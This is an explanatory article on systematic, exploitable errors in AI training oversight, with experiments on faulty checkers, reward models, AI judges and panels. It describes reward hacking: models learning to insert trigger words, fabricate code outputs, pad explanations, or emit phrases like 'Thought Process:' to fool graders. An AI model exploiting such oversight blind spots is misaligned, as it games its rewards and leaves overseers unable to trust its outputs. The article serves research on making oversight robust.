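# Systematic, exploitable errors in AI oversight: when the reward and the truth come apart

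## What an exploitable oversight error is

Developers train AI systems partly by grading their outputs and adjusting the systems to produce more of what earned high grades. The grader may be a person, another AI model or a program, and all of them make mistakes. Some mistakes are systematic, meaning that the grader makes them whenever an output has a certain property. If such a mistake raises the grades of bad outputs, and the system can produce outputs with that property, training will tend to teach it to do so. *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions*, a list of open problems from the AI company Anthropic, calls these mistakes "systematic, exploitable errors in the oversight signal".

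A small arithmetic experiment shows every element of an exploitable oversight error. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter language model on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program checked each answer against the correct one, but the researchers had deliberately made it pass any output containing the word "python", whatever the answer. The model learned to write Python-like code followed by a made-up number where the code's output would go, rather than just inserting the word. One such output for the sum above ended in −33.054 instead of the correct 79.637. On new questions, the trained model got 0.6% right. The same model got 85.6% when trained with a sound checker, and 20.6% before any of this training, measured with the sampling settings used in training.

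### The training loop and its proxies

The producer is the system being trained, which papers on reinforcement learning call the policy and write as π. The overseer is whatever grades the producer's output, which in the arithmetic case is the faulty program. The proxy reward is the score the overseer gives. The true reward is the score the same output would get if it were judged correctly by the standard the designers intend. Training pushes up the proxy reward, but this raises the true reward only to the extent that the two agree.

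In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and developers fit a second network, the reward model, to predict which answer people will prefer. The producer then trains against the reward model's score. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, give the objective as the producer π that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

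where x is a prompt, y an output, r the reward model's score, π_ref the starting model and β the strength of a penalty. The proxy here is two steps from the truth, since the reward model approximates people's judgements and those judgements approximate quality. Some developers replace the people with an AI judge, and the producer then inherits that judge's blind spots.

The penalty term is the KL divergence, which measures how far the producer has moved from the starting model. It is the average, over the trained producer's outputs, of the logarithm of how many times more probable each output is now than under the starting model. It is zero if nothing has changed. If the starting model used some phrase in one answer out of a hundred, and the trained producer uses it in every answer but is otherwise the same, the divergence is the natural logarithm of 100, or about 4.6 nats (the nat is the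 unit for natural logarithms). The divergence would be the same whether the phrase made the answers better or worse.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a program that compares the producer's final answer with a key, or runs its code against tests, and gives a reward of 1 or 0. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty checkers, Gupta and Joshi (2026) describe the usual update rule. The producer answers the same question several times, and the rule weights each attempt by its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Attempts above the average become more probable. If every attempt passes, none is above the average, so the producer learns nothing from that group. Gupta and Joshi also point out that the rule amplifies whatever the checker accepts, including wrong answers.

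Best-of-n selection can exploit an overseer without any training. The system draws n outputs, the overseer scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. A larger draw is more likely to contain an output that the overseer overrates. There is a limit to how far selection can move the output distribution from the starting model. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) quotes an earlier result that the KL divergence between the two is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 1.8 nats for sixteen draws.

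### The gap between the two rewards

Write J(π) for the true reward averaged over the producer's outputs, and Ĵ(π) for the proxy reward averaged over the same outputs. The signed proxy gap is

g(π) = Ĵ(π) − J(π)

A positive gap means that the overseer is on the whole too generous, a negative one that it is too harsh. (Wang and colleagues use the name "proxy gap" for true reward minus proxy reward on a single output, so their sign is the reverse.)

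The subtraction makes sense only if both rewards are on the same scale. If a judge marks out of ten and a test suite gives 0 or 1, the gap will be large mostly because the units differ. Even on a shared scale, the size of the gap can mislead. If an overseer adds 0.2 to every score, the gap is 0.2, but this does no harm because the outputs are still ranked correctly. Wahi suggests also reporting how much the gap has grown since the starting model, which removes a constant offset like this, and always reporting the two averages.

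That last request matters because the gap alone can mislead. In one run, Egashira and colleagues had the checker reject half of all correct answers at random, and the arithmetic model's accuracy still rose from about 20% to 84.1%. Because the checker rewarded only half of the correct answers, the gap must have gone from roughly −0.10 to −0.42. Someone looking only at the gap would see a fourfold deterioration, even though the model's accuracy had quadrupled.

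A positive gap between proxy and true reward also needs careful interpretation. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) had a producer model explain why an access rule allowed or blocked a request by citing the features that determined the decision. A program can work out exactly which features determine the decision for each of the 124,416 possible requests, so the true reward is known. One overseer checked only whether the cited features were enough to determine the decision. Citing nearly every feature always passes this check, and the producer learned to pad its explanations. One explanation from late in training cites eight features when three determine the decision. The proxy reward ended at 0.940 while the true reward fell from 0.731 to 0.667, a gap of 0.27. Another overseer checked only that the explanation stated the right decision. Its proxy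 reward reached 1.000 within a few steps and the true reward drifted to 0.714, a gap of about 0.29. The two gaps are almost equal, but training in the first run taught the producer to pad, whereas in the second run nearly every output already passed and 137 of 150 training steps taught the producer nothing.

An exact true reward is rarely available, so most experiments use a stronger evaluator in its place, called a reference reward or gold reward, which has faults of its own. The designers must also decide what the true reward should measure. Gupta and Joshi give the example of a correct answer reached by invalid steps, which is a success if the designers want correct answers and a false positive if they want valid reasoning.

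According to Goodhart's law, when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. This is a tendency with exceptions, such as the overseer who adds 0.2 to every score, since a constant error doesn't change which answers score highest. Whether a proxy remains a good measure once it becomes a target depends on what its errors correlate with.

### Random, systematic and exploitable errors

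If an overseer gives each output a reward of 1 or 0, a false positive is a bad output that gets a 1, and a false negative is a good output that gets a 0.

An error is random if its probability depends only on whether the output is truly good. This means that once the true reward is fixed, the proxy reward is statistically independent of the question and of everything else about the output. For example, a checker that reverses one verdict in five at random makes random errors. The producer cannot attract these errors, because every bad answer has the same chance of being accepted. On average, a good answer receives more reward than a bad one by 1 minus the false-positive rate minus the false-negative rate. With both rates at 20%, the learning signal shrinks to 60% of its proper size but still points in the right direction. When the checker in the arithmetic study accepted half of all wrong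 answers at random, the small model ended at 82.2%, against 85.6% with a sound checker. Training does not always tolerate random errors this well, and a second model in that study, OLMo3-7B, dropped from 93.5% to 80.0% when the checker randomly rejected half of its correct answers. Gupta and Joshi also report a Llama model that collapsed when 30% of verdicts were reversed, although the formula predicts only slower learning.

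An error is systematic if it depends on some further property of the question or the output. A checker that compares strings and has "1/2" in its answer key will reject "0.5" no matter how many times it runs. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK AI Security Institute, argues that asking human judges the same question often enough averages out noise but does not correct a systematic error, and that the only way around such an error is to ask different questions.

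An error is exploitable if it is a systematic false positive and the producer can generate its trigger, the property that sets it off, often enough for training to reinforce it. For example, some AI judges approve a response that consists of a single colon, which any producer can write. In one training run described in the survey, the judge tended to wrongly approve the opening phrases of reasoning, and 94% of the outputs ended up as the words "Thought Process:".

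Many systematic errors don't meet this definition. A false negative withholds reward, so the producer gains by avoiding whatever triggers it. When Egashira and colleagues made their checker reject correct answers that used a common formatting mark, the small model dropped the mark and finished at 85.2%, almost the same as with the sound checker. When the checker instead rejected every answer in English, the same model learned to do the maths in Chinese. The behaviour is odd, but the answers still had to be right. False negatives can still do damage if they are so broad that they leave no reward to earn. If an overseer rejects everything in some field, the producer learns nothing there.

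A systematic false positive is harmless in the same sense if the producer never reaches it. The "python" fault that ruined one model had no effect on another, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which never wrote the word during training. A checker that passed any answer whose length fell in a certain range was also hard to exploit. In most settings it passed fewer than 30% of wrong answers, though it did worse with wide ranges. Exploitability therefore depends on both the overseer and the producer. Arunkumar and colleagues describe it as "optimism about a behaviour the policy can reach". An overseer that was safe with last year's producer may not be safe with this year's, even if the overseer hasn't changed.

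### Neighbouring problems

A one-off mistake, such as an annotator's misclick, gives training no pattern to reinforce. A wrong entry in an answer key is a less clear case. It is systematic because it recurs whenever the question comes up, but the producer does not choose its questions. In a study that Gupta and Joshi summarise, researchers used a model's own wrong answers as the key, and accuracy fell by 1.5 points with a tenth of the labels wrong and by 9.8 points with all of them wrong. The loss from wrong entries grows with their number, whereas an exploitable error can start out rare and still become dominant.

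The instructions can also be wrong even when the overseer makes no mistake. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models on medical and scientific questions with rubrics, which are weighted checklists that an AI judge applies to each answer. They isolated the judge's errors by comparing its verdicts with those of three stronger models using the same checklist, and the checklist's shortcomings by comparing strong judges with and without it. Even when a model had been trained with a good judge, the judges with the checklist preferred it to the untrained model, while those without the checklist preferred the untrained one. The trained model's answers had become more complete, which the checklists rewarded, but also less accurate and less concise, a problem that a better judge would not have fixed. Wahi counts both omitted requirements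 and wrong verdicts as proxy error, which is reasonable if the true reward means overall quality, but their different remedies are a good reason to distinguish them.

The last neighbouring problem is a producer that ends up with the wrong goal even though every reward was right. *AGI Ruin*, a Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) essay on why advanced AI may be lethal, argues that training on an exact objective does not put that objective inside the system. For example, evolution selected humans strictly for reproductive fitness, yet humans use contraception. The essay offers only this analogy and no experiment, but the problem it describes is separate from oversight error because a perfect overseer would not solve it. The essay discusses human raters' mistakes separately. Because those mistakes are regular, the best predictor of human ratings also predicts the mistakes, including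 high scores for the cases that provoke them.

### What scalable oversight needs

Scalable oversight is the attempt to keep judgements reliable when the evaluator, whether a person or a program, is less capable than the model it judges. *Confirmation Bias*, by Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, describes the aim as letting evaluators verify the work of such models. The evaluator usually gets help from AI. For example, a model may break a hard question into easier ones, or two models may argue opposite sides in front of the evaluator.

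Anthropic compares the situation with that of a student whose tests are written by a less intelligent teacher. The student can learn which answers the teacher will mark as correct and give those even when the student knows they are wrong. On this account, the danger begins when the producer can model the difference between the proxy reward and the true one. The arithmetic case suggests that far less ability can be enough. A model of 1.7 billion parameters did not need to model its checker, because outputs containing the word received higher rewards and training made such outputs more common. A more capable producer can also generate triggers that a weaker one would never find by chance.

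Lowering the overseer's error rate is not enough by itself. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that when training rewards approval, the remaining mistakes are concentrated among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. This is an argument about future AI research agents, not a measurement, but it follows from how selection works, since training removes only the errors that reviewers notice. The post *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* addresses the same difficulty by distinguishing the questions people ordinarily face from those that reach a human judge once AI debaters have trained to win. If the judge is wrong about one ordinary question in a hundred, but the debaters have learned to steer every dispute to such questions, the judge will be wrong nearly every time.

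## Where overseers make systematic errors

People, reward models, programs and AI judges make different kinds of errors, largely because they check different things. Some mostly reject good answers, while others mostly accept bad ones, an error that a producer may learn to exploit.

### People

Human evaluators tend to err by accepting wrong answers, at least when they know what the AI system answered and believe that it is usually right. Psychologists distinguish automation bias, the tendency to assume that a machine's answer is correct and neglect evidence against it, from confirmation bias, the more general tendency to favour whatever supports an existing belief. Recchia and colleagues studied how these biases affect people who must judge a model that knows more than they do.

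Bowman and colleagues (2022) found that people who could chat with a language model answered difficult questions better than either the people or the model alone, and suggested that cross-examining the model helped. Recchia and colleagues began by reexamining the transcripts. On MMLU, a test of factual knowledge, participants averaged 4.5 conversation turns when they answered correctly and 5.6 when they answered incorrectly. Each extra turn was associated with 7% lower odds of being right, and people did best when they did not consult the model. The researchers suspect that many participants answered on their own when they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the model.

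A person who answers the questions they know and accepts the model's answers on the rest can outscore both the model and their own unaided work without anyone catching a mistake. Suppose a person knows the answers to 40% of a set of four-option questions. Working alone and guessing the rest, they score 55%. If the model gets 60% right regardless of which questions the person knows, the two together score 76%, because the person supplies the first 40% and the model gets 60% of the remainder right. The advantage over the model disappears once the model can also answer every question the person can.

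The transcripts do not prove this, since hard questions would also produce longer conversations. On a second task, participants had five minutes to answer questions about a story too long to read in that time, and the number of turns made no difference. Recchia and colleagues point out that people could rarely have known these answers in advance. That fits their account, but it also means deference cannot explain why people and the model together did well on this task too.

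Their own first experiment gave 192 people four two-choice questions each and let them consult GPT-3.5. Few people could have done much better than guessing without help. The model alone got 75% right, and people who consulted it got 69%, significantly worse. Half of the participants also read a short argument by the model for each of the two answers. They got 73%, not significantly different from the model alone.

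For the main experiment, the researchers hired 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom and gave each 48 two-option questions on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Participants first estimated how likely each option was. They then read a long answer by the June 2023 version of GPT-4, knowing that its answers were usually but not always right, and estimated again. Finally, they researched the question online for about twenty minutes, without using AI, and gave a last estimate. Half the participants also received six questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

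The extra help made no significant difference. Participants with it got 73% of answers right, and those without it got 74%. GPT-4 alone got 75% right, so accepting all its answers would have worked at least as well as spending twenty minutes checking each one. In the first of two waves, participants with the extra help did slightly worse (72% against 74%), but this comparison was exploratory and the difference did not recur in the second wave.

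Participants became more confident in GPT-4's answers after doing research, even on the twelve questions where it was wrong. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so the research helped somewhat. Several wrote that they trusted the model more because they had found nothing to contradict it. But finding nothing is weak evidence if the search was unlikely to turn up a contradiction. Suppose twenty minutes of searching exposes one wrong answer in five and never casts doubt on a right one. If the model is right 75% of the time, finding nothing should raise confidence in its answer only to 79%.

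Long, fluent answers probably make this worse. A long answer contains many true claims even when its conclusion is false, and Recchia and colleagues suspect that participants grew more confident each time they confirmed one. GPT-4's suggested questions did not help much. Experts judged that on average only 39% of them would lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

The experiments used lay judges, two-option questions and weak forms of assistance, and the researchers say their results are little evidence about stronger methods such as multi-round debate. They add that they know of no published test in which a scalable oversight method with human judges did better than just showing people a frontier model's own answer.

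### Learned reward models

A reward model learns from human judgements, so it can inherit their biases. It can also acquire new ones, because the only thing it learns from each comparison is which of two answers someone preferred. Developers usually fit it so that the probability of a person preferring answer A to answer B is

1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

where r is the score. The best-known biases are towards length and towards agreement with the user, and they have somewhat different causes.

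One systematic error is to reward length itself. For example, people might prefer the longer answer in 700 of 1,000 pairs because longer answers tend to contain more of what the question needs. A reward model given only which answer was longer would fit these data best by scoring the longer one 0.85 points higher, the natural logarithm of 700/300. A real reward model also receives the content, but length is an easy feature to learn. The only evidence against rewarding length would come from comparisons between a padded answer and a concise one that says the same thing, and such pairs will be scarce if the answers came from a model that seldom pads.

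Collecting the missing pairs should reduce a bias of this kind. It will not reduce a bias toward agreement if the people comparing answers prefer ones that agree with them, because new comparisons will show the same preference.

Style can mislead even models that score each step of an argument. Gupta and Joshi report that when researchers trained a producer against one such model and then rephrased its responses, 43% of the gain in reward vanished. Reward models can also be too strict. AceMath-7B-RM, another model in the survey, accepted only 2.0% of wrong maths answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. The wrong answers in that test were artificial corruptions, which may be easier to spot than the mistakes a producer makes during training.

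### Programs

An answer checker extracts the final answer from an output and compares it with a key. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested three popular checkers on a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model's answers to four sets of maths problems. They treated GPT-4o's verdicts as the truth after confirming on 1,000 examples that these closely matched the verdicts of two human annotators. At least 99% of the answers the checkers accepted were correct, but the checkers accepted only 86% to 93% of correct answers on average, depending on the checker, and as few as 78% on one set. On general science questions, they accepted only 35% to 58% of correct answers.

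Recall suffers because no list of rules covers every way of writing an answer. In one of the paper's examples, the checker rejected 45° because the key had π/4. Recall also depends on the checker's settings. In an audit that Gupta and Joshi describe, four configurations of widely used maths checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same rewritten answers, all mathematically identical to the key. The audit also found that one checker wrongly accepted answers that were off by one whenever the key was 10,000 or more. This error is systematic, but a producer can gain little from it, because its answer must already be within one of the right number.

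Unit tests usually err in the opposite direction. They run a program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones, so any program that behaves correctly on those inputs will pass. A sorting function that deletes duplicates, for example, passes every test in which the list has no duplicates. Gupta and Joshi's survey collects several measurements of how often this matters:

- When researchers gave HumanEval, a set of small programming tasks, 80 times as many tests, pass rates fell by up to 19.3–28.9%.
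- On MBPP, a similar set, 15.3% of a base model's programs passed the original tests and failed an extended version. Inspection showed that only about half of these programs were really wrong, so the extended tests had false negatives of their own.
- On SWE-bench Verified, where the task is to repair real software, an automated attacker that could try repeatedly found a known-incorrect repair that passed the tests on 28.5% of the sampled tasks.

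Answer keys tend to reject correct answers because they list only one acceptable output, whereas test suites tend to accept wrong code because they check only a few of the required behaviours. But the direction of a test suite's errors also depends on who wrote it. When a language model wrote replacement tests for code tasks, 61.9% of them were defective and rejected the correct repair.

### Judging models

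One reason to use a language model as a judge is that it can recognise that 45° and π/4 are the same angle. But it can also accept wrong answers that any string comparison would reject. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, compared a rule-based checker with a language model judge on the 500 problems in MATH-500. The checker wrongly rejected 52 answers and wrongly accepted none, while the judge wrongly rejected 81 and wrongly accepted 168.

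Gupta and Joshi cite the judge's results as 33.6% false positives and 16.2% false negatives. These are shares of all 500 answers, so the judge's error rates on wrong answers and on right answers must each be higher. Half of the answers being correct is a reasonable guess, since the model that wrote them averages 52% on this test before training. In that case, the judge would have accepted 67% of the wrong answers and 68% of the right ones, and its verdicts would have carried almost no information.

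This case is not typical, because the judge that Cai and colleagues describe had only 1.5 billion parameters and had to decide from the problem and the solution alone, without an answer key. When Huang and colleagues gave judges the key, even models of that size had a precision of at least 0.94 on ordinary answers. A judge without a key also has particular trouble with hard problems. In one study from the survey, such a judge rejected 49% of the correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems, but only 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter.

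Testing a judge on ordinary answers reveals little about how it handles deceptive ones. Huang and colleagues wrote thirteen kinds of worthless answer, some based on outputs that producers had found during training, and tested judges with them on 471 problems. One small maths model accepted 78% of the answers of one kind. Even a 72-billion-parameter maths model accepted 12.0% on average, compared with 1.2% for a general model of the same size. Fine-tuning a judge on correct verdicts improved its precision and recall, but its acceptance of one kind of worthless answer rose from 22% to 35%, while its acceptance of another kind fell.

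The two judges that best resisted misleading answers give a verdict directly, without first writing out their reasoning. They accepted about 1% or less of these answers in each of the main categories. Huang and colleagues suggest that a misleading answer can steer a judge's reasoning before it reaches a verdict, and that training only on verdicts teaches a judge to ignore superficial features.

Rates like these depend heavily on the set-up. Another study in Gupta and Joshi's survey tested judges with very short meaningless answers and stock opening phrases, and found average false-positive rates of 80.6% for Llama-3-70B, 66.8% for Qwen2.5-72B and 14.6% for GPT-4o. The same general model, Qwen2.5-72B, accepted only 1.2% in Huang and colleagues' test. Their prompt told the judges to reject nonsensical answers, which may explain part of the difference.

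### Wrong verdicts and wrong criteria

Many tasks have no answer key, so the judge works from a rubric. Suppose a rubric for a question about chest pain awards a point for listing possible causes. If an answer lists none and the judge awards the point anyway, the judge has misapplied the rubric. If an answer lists thirty causes, most of them irrelevant, and the judge awards the point, the judge has applied the rubric correctly, but the criterion is flawed because it doesn't require the causes to be relevant.

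Most published error rates concern verdicts. According to Gupta and Joshi, false positives from the weak judge in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments came to 10.3% on medical rubrics and 19.8% on science ones, while its false negatives came to 6.8% and 4.4% respectively. Many judges do poorly on harder cases. On the harder half of a set of disputed rubric items, the balanced accuracy of 18 judges ranged from 56% to 85%, where guessing would give 50%. Balanced accuracy is the average of a judge's accuracy on criteria that were met and its accuracy on criteria that were not.

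The quality of the criteria also matters. In one experiment from the survey, producers scored 35.9 on HealthBench, a medical test, when trained on rubrics written with a reference answer, and 32.0 when trained on rubrics written without one.

Even in formal proof, where wrong verdicts should be rarest, a checker can accept a proof of the wrong statement. The core of Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, certifies that a proof establishes the statement as written in Lean's language, but it cannot certify that the statement expresses the intended problem. An audit of five formal mathematics benchmarks reported 4,833 faults, including statements so empty that proving them meant nothing and others that nobody could prove.

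### Panels of judges

One obvious response to a fallible judge is to ask several and take a majority vote. This works well if their errors are independent. Suppose each judge is wrong on 20% of questions. Three independent judges produce a wrong majority 10.4% of the time, because at least two must err on the same question. Now suppose instead that one question in ten contains a trap that catches every judge, and that their remaining errors are independent. Each judge is still wrong 20% of the time, but the panel does worse:

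| Number of judges | Wrong majority, independent errors | Wrong majority, with a shared trap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 10.4% | 13.1% |
| 9 | 2.0% | 10.1% |

When all the judges share an error, no panel of them can bring the error rate below 10%. A producer that has learned to trigger that error will fool all nine judges as easily as one.

To find out how much real judges' errors overlap, Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine language models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences. For each pair, the models had to decide whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled every pair, and their most common label counted as correct. The measure of overlap is the correlation φ between two judges' errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the judges always err together. With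 k judges, the variance of their average error is (1 + (k − 1)φ)/k times that of a single judge. For n independent judges it would be 1/n. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent votes that the panel is worth:

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

The average correlation was 0.391, so nine judges were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent votes. Five judges were equivalent to almost 2, and even an unlimited number would be equivalent to only 1/0.391, or about 2.6. The panel was right on 72.0% of pairs, and the best single judge on 71.8%. Independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94% as a panel. On two further sets of questions, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points.

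Some of these shared errors may be defensible readings. Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which the human labellers disagreed, and nine models that all reject the most popular label might be right. But ambiguity is unlikely to be the main cause, because the panel was worth only about two votes even when choosing the better of two responses, where its accuracy was far higher. Shared difficulty doesn't explain much either, because most of the shortfall remained after Kohli allowed for how much people had disagreed about each pair.

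Panels can still be useful. Kohli notes that earlier work in their favour compared them with the average judge, and a panel does protect a developer who doesn't know which judge is best. More complex ways of combining the votes have had mixed results. Established methods that weight judges by their reliability closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting, even when Kohli supplied them with the correct answers. Gupta and Joshi describe a method that models what the judges' errors have in common, and it beat majority voting on most benchmarks. Agreement among the judges is also a weaker sign of correctness than it appears. In Kohli's main test, all nine judges gave the same label to 319 pairs, and 29 of those labels were wrong.

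## How training finds an error and reinforces it

The reward is the only information about an answer's quality that a training update uses. A mistaken reward therefore changes the producer in the same way as a correct one. The damage depends on which outputs receive mistaken rewards and how often the producer writes them.

### From rewards to reinforcement

The update rule introduced earlier, which compares several answers to the same question, is called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The update raises an answer's probability more when its advantage is larger, and lowers it when the advantage is negative.

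Suppose the producer writes eight answers, four of them correct. Two of the wrong answers contain a trigger, so the checker passes them. Six answers now get a reward of 1, so the average reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43.

| Answers | Number | Advantage with a sound checker | Advantage with the faulty checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 4 | +1.00 | +0.58 |
| Wrong, with the trigger | 2 | −1.00 | +0.58 |
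| Wrong, without the trigger | 2 | −1.00 | −1.73 |

The faulty checker reinforces the triggered answers as much as the correct ones, whereas a sound checker would have made the triggered answers less likely. If this happens on many questions, the model eventually stops giving unrewarded answers. Every answer then passes, and learning stops while some of the answers are still wrong.

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) offers a mathematical model that suggests how the correct and triggered answers would compete. It groups answers into modes, or recurring ways of solving a problem. With a perfect checker, the correct mode that starts out most probable eventually crowds out the other correct modes. Correctness enters the equations only through the reward, so a wrong mode that always passes would behave exactly like a correct one. In the example, if all four correct answers use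 one method, that method starts with half of the probability and crowds out the trigger, which starts with a quarter. But if they use four different methods, each starts with an eighth, and the trigger crowds them out even though correct answers outnumber it two to one. Real training is messier, and the competition slows as unrewarded answers become rare, so a run may well end with a mixture.

### Random errors

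Random errors give the producer no pattern to exploit, but they shrink the difference in reward between correct and wrong answers. A correct answer earns on average 1 minus the false-negative rate (FNR), and a wrong answer earns the false-positive rate (FPR). The difference between the two is

J = 1 − FPR − FNR

Statisticians call this Youden's index. Subtracting the group's average from every reward leaves the difference unchanged, and dividing by the standard deviation σ makes it J/σ. If p is the probability of a wrong answer and η the learning rate, then in the simplest version of Rad and colleagues' model, with one kind of correct answer and one kind of wrong answer, p changes at the rate

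dp/dt = −η · (J/σ) · p²(1 − p)²

Only J can be negative here, so its sign determines the direction of learning. If J is positive, wrong answers disappear, and noise in the checker only affects how long this takes. If J is zero, there is no systematic change. If J is negative, correct answers disappear.

To test these predictions, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, on about 10,000 Python programming problems while randomly reversing the unit tests' pass/fail results. They ran each setting five times, for 1,410 steps per run. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of a separate set of problems on its first attempt.

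| J | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

Learning reversed direction where the theory predicted. When J was −0.1, the checker was only slightly worse than chance, yet the model lost almost all of its ability.

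The experiment gives weaker support to the claim that noise only slows learning. The model gained 8.0 points when J was 1, 5.8 points when it was 0.7, and on average 2.5 points when it was 0.3, so the gains were almost proportional to J. Either slower learning or a lower final accuracy would produce this pattern, and Rad and colleagues acknowledge that the runs were too short to distinguish them.

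False positives also did more harm than false negatives at the same J, possibly because of the standard deviation, σ. When few answers are correct and the checker rejects most of those, rewards are so rare that σ is small, and dividing by it enlarges the signal. At the model's starting accuracy, J/σ is about 1.6 with only false negatives and 0.7 with only false positives. In groups of eight, the difference is in the same direction but smaller, because most groups would contain no reward. Rad and colleagues instead cite their predictions about the final stage of training, but those predictions favour the checker with only false positives.

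### How much noise training tolerates

Some models learn well from very noisy rewards. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen-2.5-7B on 57,000 maths problems and reversed the rewards on a random 40% of questions, so that on those questions every correct answer earned 0 and every wrong answer earned 1. This makes J only 0.2, but accuracy on the MATH-500 test still rose from 5% to a peak of 72.0%, compared with 75.9% when all the rewards were right. When they reversed half of the rewards, making J zero, training failed. They trained with PPO, which compares each reward with a second network's prediction instead of a group average.

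The choice of model is one reason not to generalise from this result, since Llama-3.1-8B tolerated noise poorly in the same study. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reports that other researchers improved Qwen2.5 models with noisy or even random rewards, but that these gains do not carry over to Llama or OLMo models. Memorisation may partly explain the difference. Gupta and Joshi report that a maths version of Qwen2.5, given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. A model that has already seen the test may need little help from the reward. Training failed when half the rewards were reversed, which suggests that Lv and colleagues' model needed some real signal, but their result may still overstate how much noise other models could tolerate.

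The training set-up matters too. In another study that Gupta and Joshi describe, random reversals lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points under a fixed training budget and a KL penalty. The penalty pulls the producer back towards the starting model, and training settles where this pull balances the reward. If the reward signal is weaker, training settles at a worse point, and training for longer may not make up the loss.

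It is also unclear whether noise does more harm when it affects single answers or whole groups. Lv and colleagues reversed all the verdicts on a question because they expected reversing single verdicts to barely affect the final result. But in a programming study from the survey, reversing 10% of single verdicts lowered performance by 3.0 to 4.7 points, while reversing up to 15% of whole groups lowered it by less than 2.

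Lv and colleagues suspected that their model could learn despite wrong rewards because wrong answers often contain useful reasoning. To test this, they stopped checking answers and instead rewarded the model 0.025 each time it used one of 40 stock phrases, such as "First I need to", up to a total of 1, with a penalty for repetition. Accuracy still reached 70.2% before declining. The model had learned to keep revisiting its reasoning from different angles, which avoided the repetition penalty, until it reached the length limit without giving a final answer. The phrases had been a fair sign of good reasoning in the original model's outputs, but they became a less reliable sign as training rewarded them.

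### Delay, plateau and collapse

Rewarding stock phrases is a systematic error, and J is a poor guide to such errors. Egashira and colleagues designed their arithmetic experiments to compare systematic errors with random ones. The models had to add three to six decimal numbers, and the questions were new at every step so that the models could not memorise them. The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps, each with 64 questions and four answers per question, using a variant of GRPO. They started with a perfect checker and introduced one error at a time.

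Training with an imperfect checker can have three bad outcomes. In a delay, the true reward lags behind that of a run with a perfect checker but ends up close to it. In a plateau, the true reward rises but levels off too early. In a collapse, it eventually falls. The table shows the accuracy of the trained models on 500 new questions. Before training, the Qwen model answered 20.6% correctly and the OLMo model 16.2%.

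| What the faulty checker did | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing wrong | 85.6% | 93.5% | Normal learning |
| Passed 20% of wrong answers at random | 84.0% | 89.7% | Delay |
| Failed correct answers with a common formatting mark | 85.2% | 93.0% | Delay |
| Passed answers within 10% of the correct value | 69.2% | 54.3% | Plateau |
| Passed any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% | Plateau |
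| Passed any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% | Collapse |

Near misses led to a plateau because they were easy to learn. By about step 50, the checker passed nearly every wrong answer. Almost all answers in a group then had the same reward, so the reward did little to make the models more precise.

The two word triggers had very different effects even though the checker treated them identically. When the trigger was "Certainly", the models began the answer with it and then solved the sum, usually correctly. When it was "python", they wrote code and made up its output. Training reinforces whole outputs, so it also reinforces whatever a model tends to write along with the trigger.

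The checker's starting error rate did not predict how much harm it did. Egashira and colleagues also tested a checker that tolerated near misses in only one direction, passing wrong answers that were slightly too high but not ones that were slightly too low, or the reverse. This checker accepted fewer wrong answers at the start than the two-sided version, but the trained models did worse, especially OLMo. This is probably because a one-sided tolerance consistently pushes the model away from the correct value, while a two-sided tolerance rewards overestimates and underestimates alike.

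J is no better a predictor, because it averages over all wrong answers, whereas training reinforces the particular ones that pass. If a trigger is rare at first, the checker accepts few wrong answers and J is close to 1, which implies almost normal learning. If the producer later puts the trigger in every answer, the checker accepts everything and J falls to zero. Even then, the theory of random errors predicts that accuracy will stop changing, not that it will collapse.

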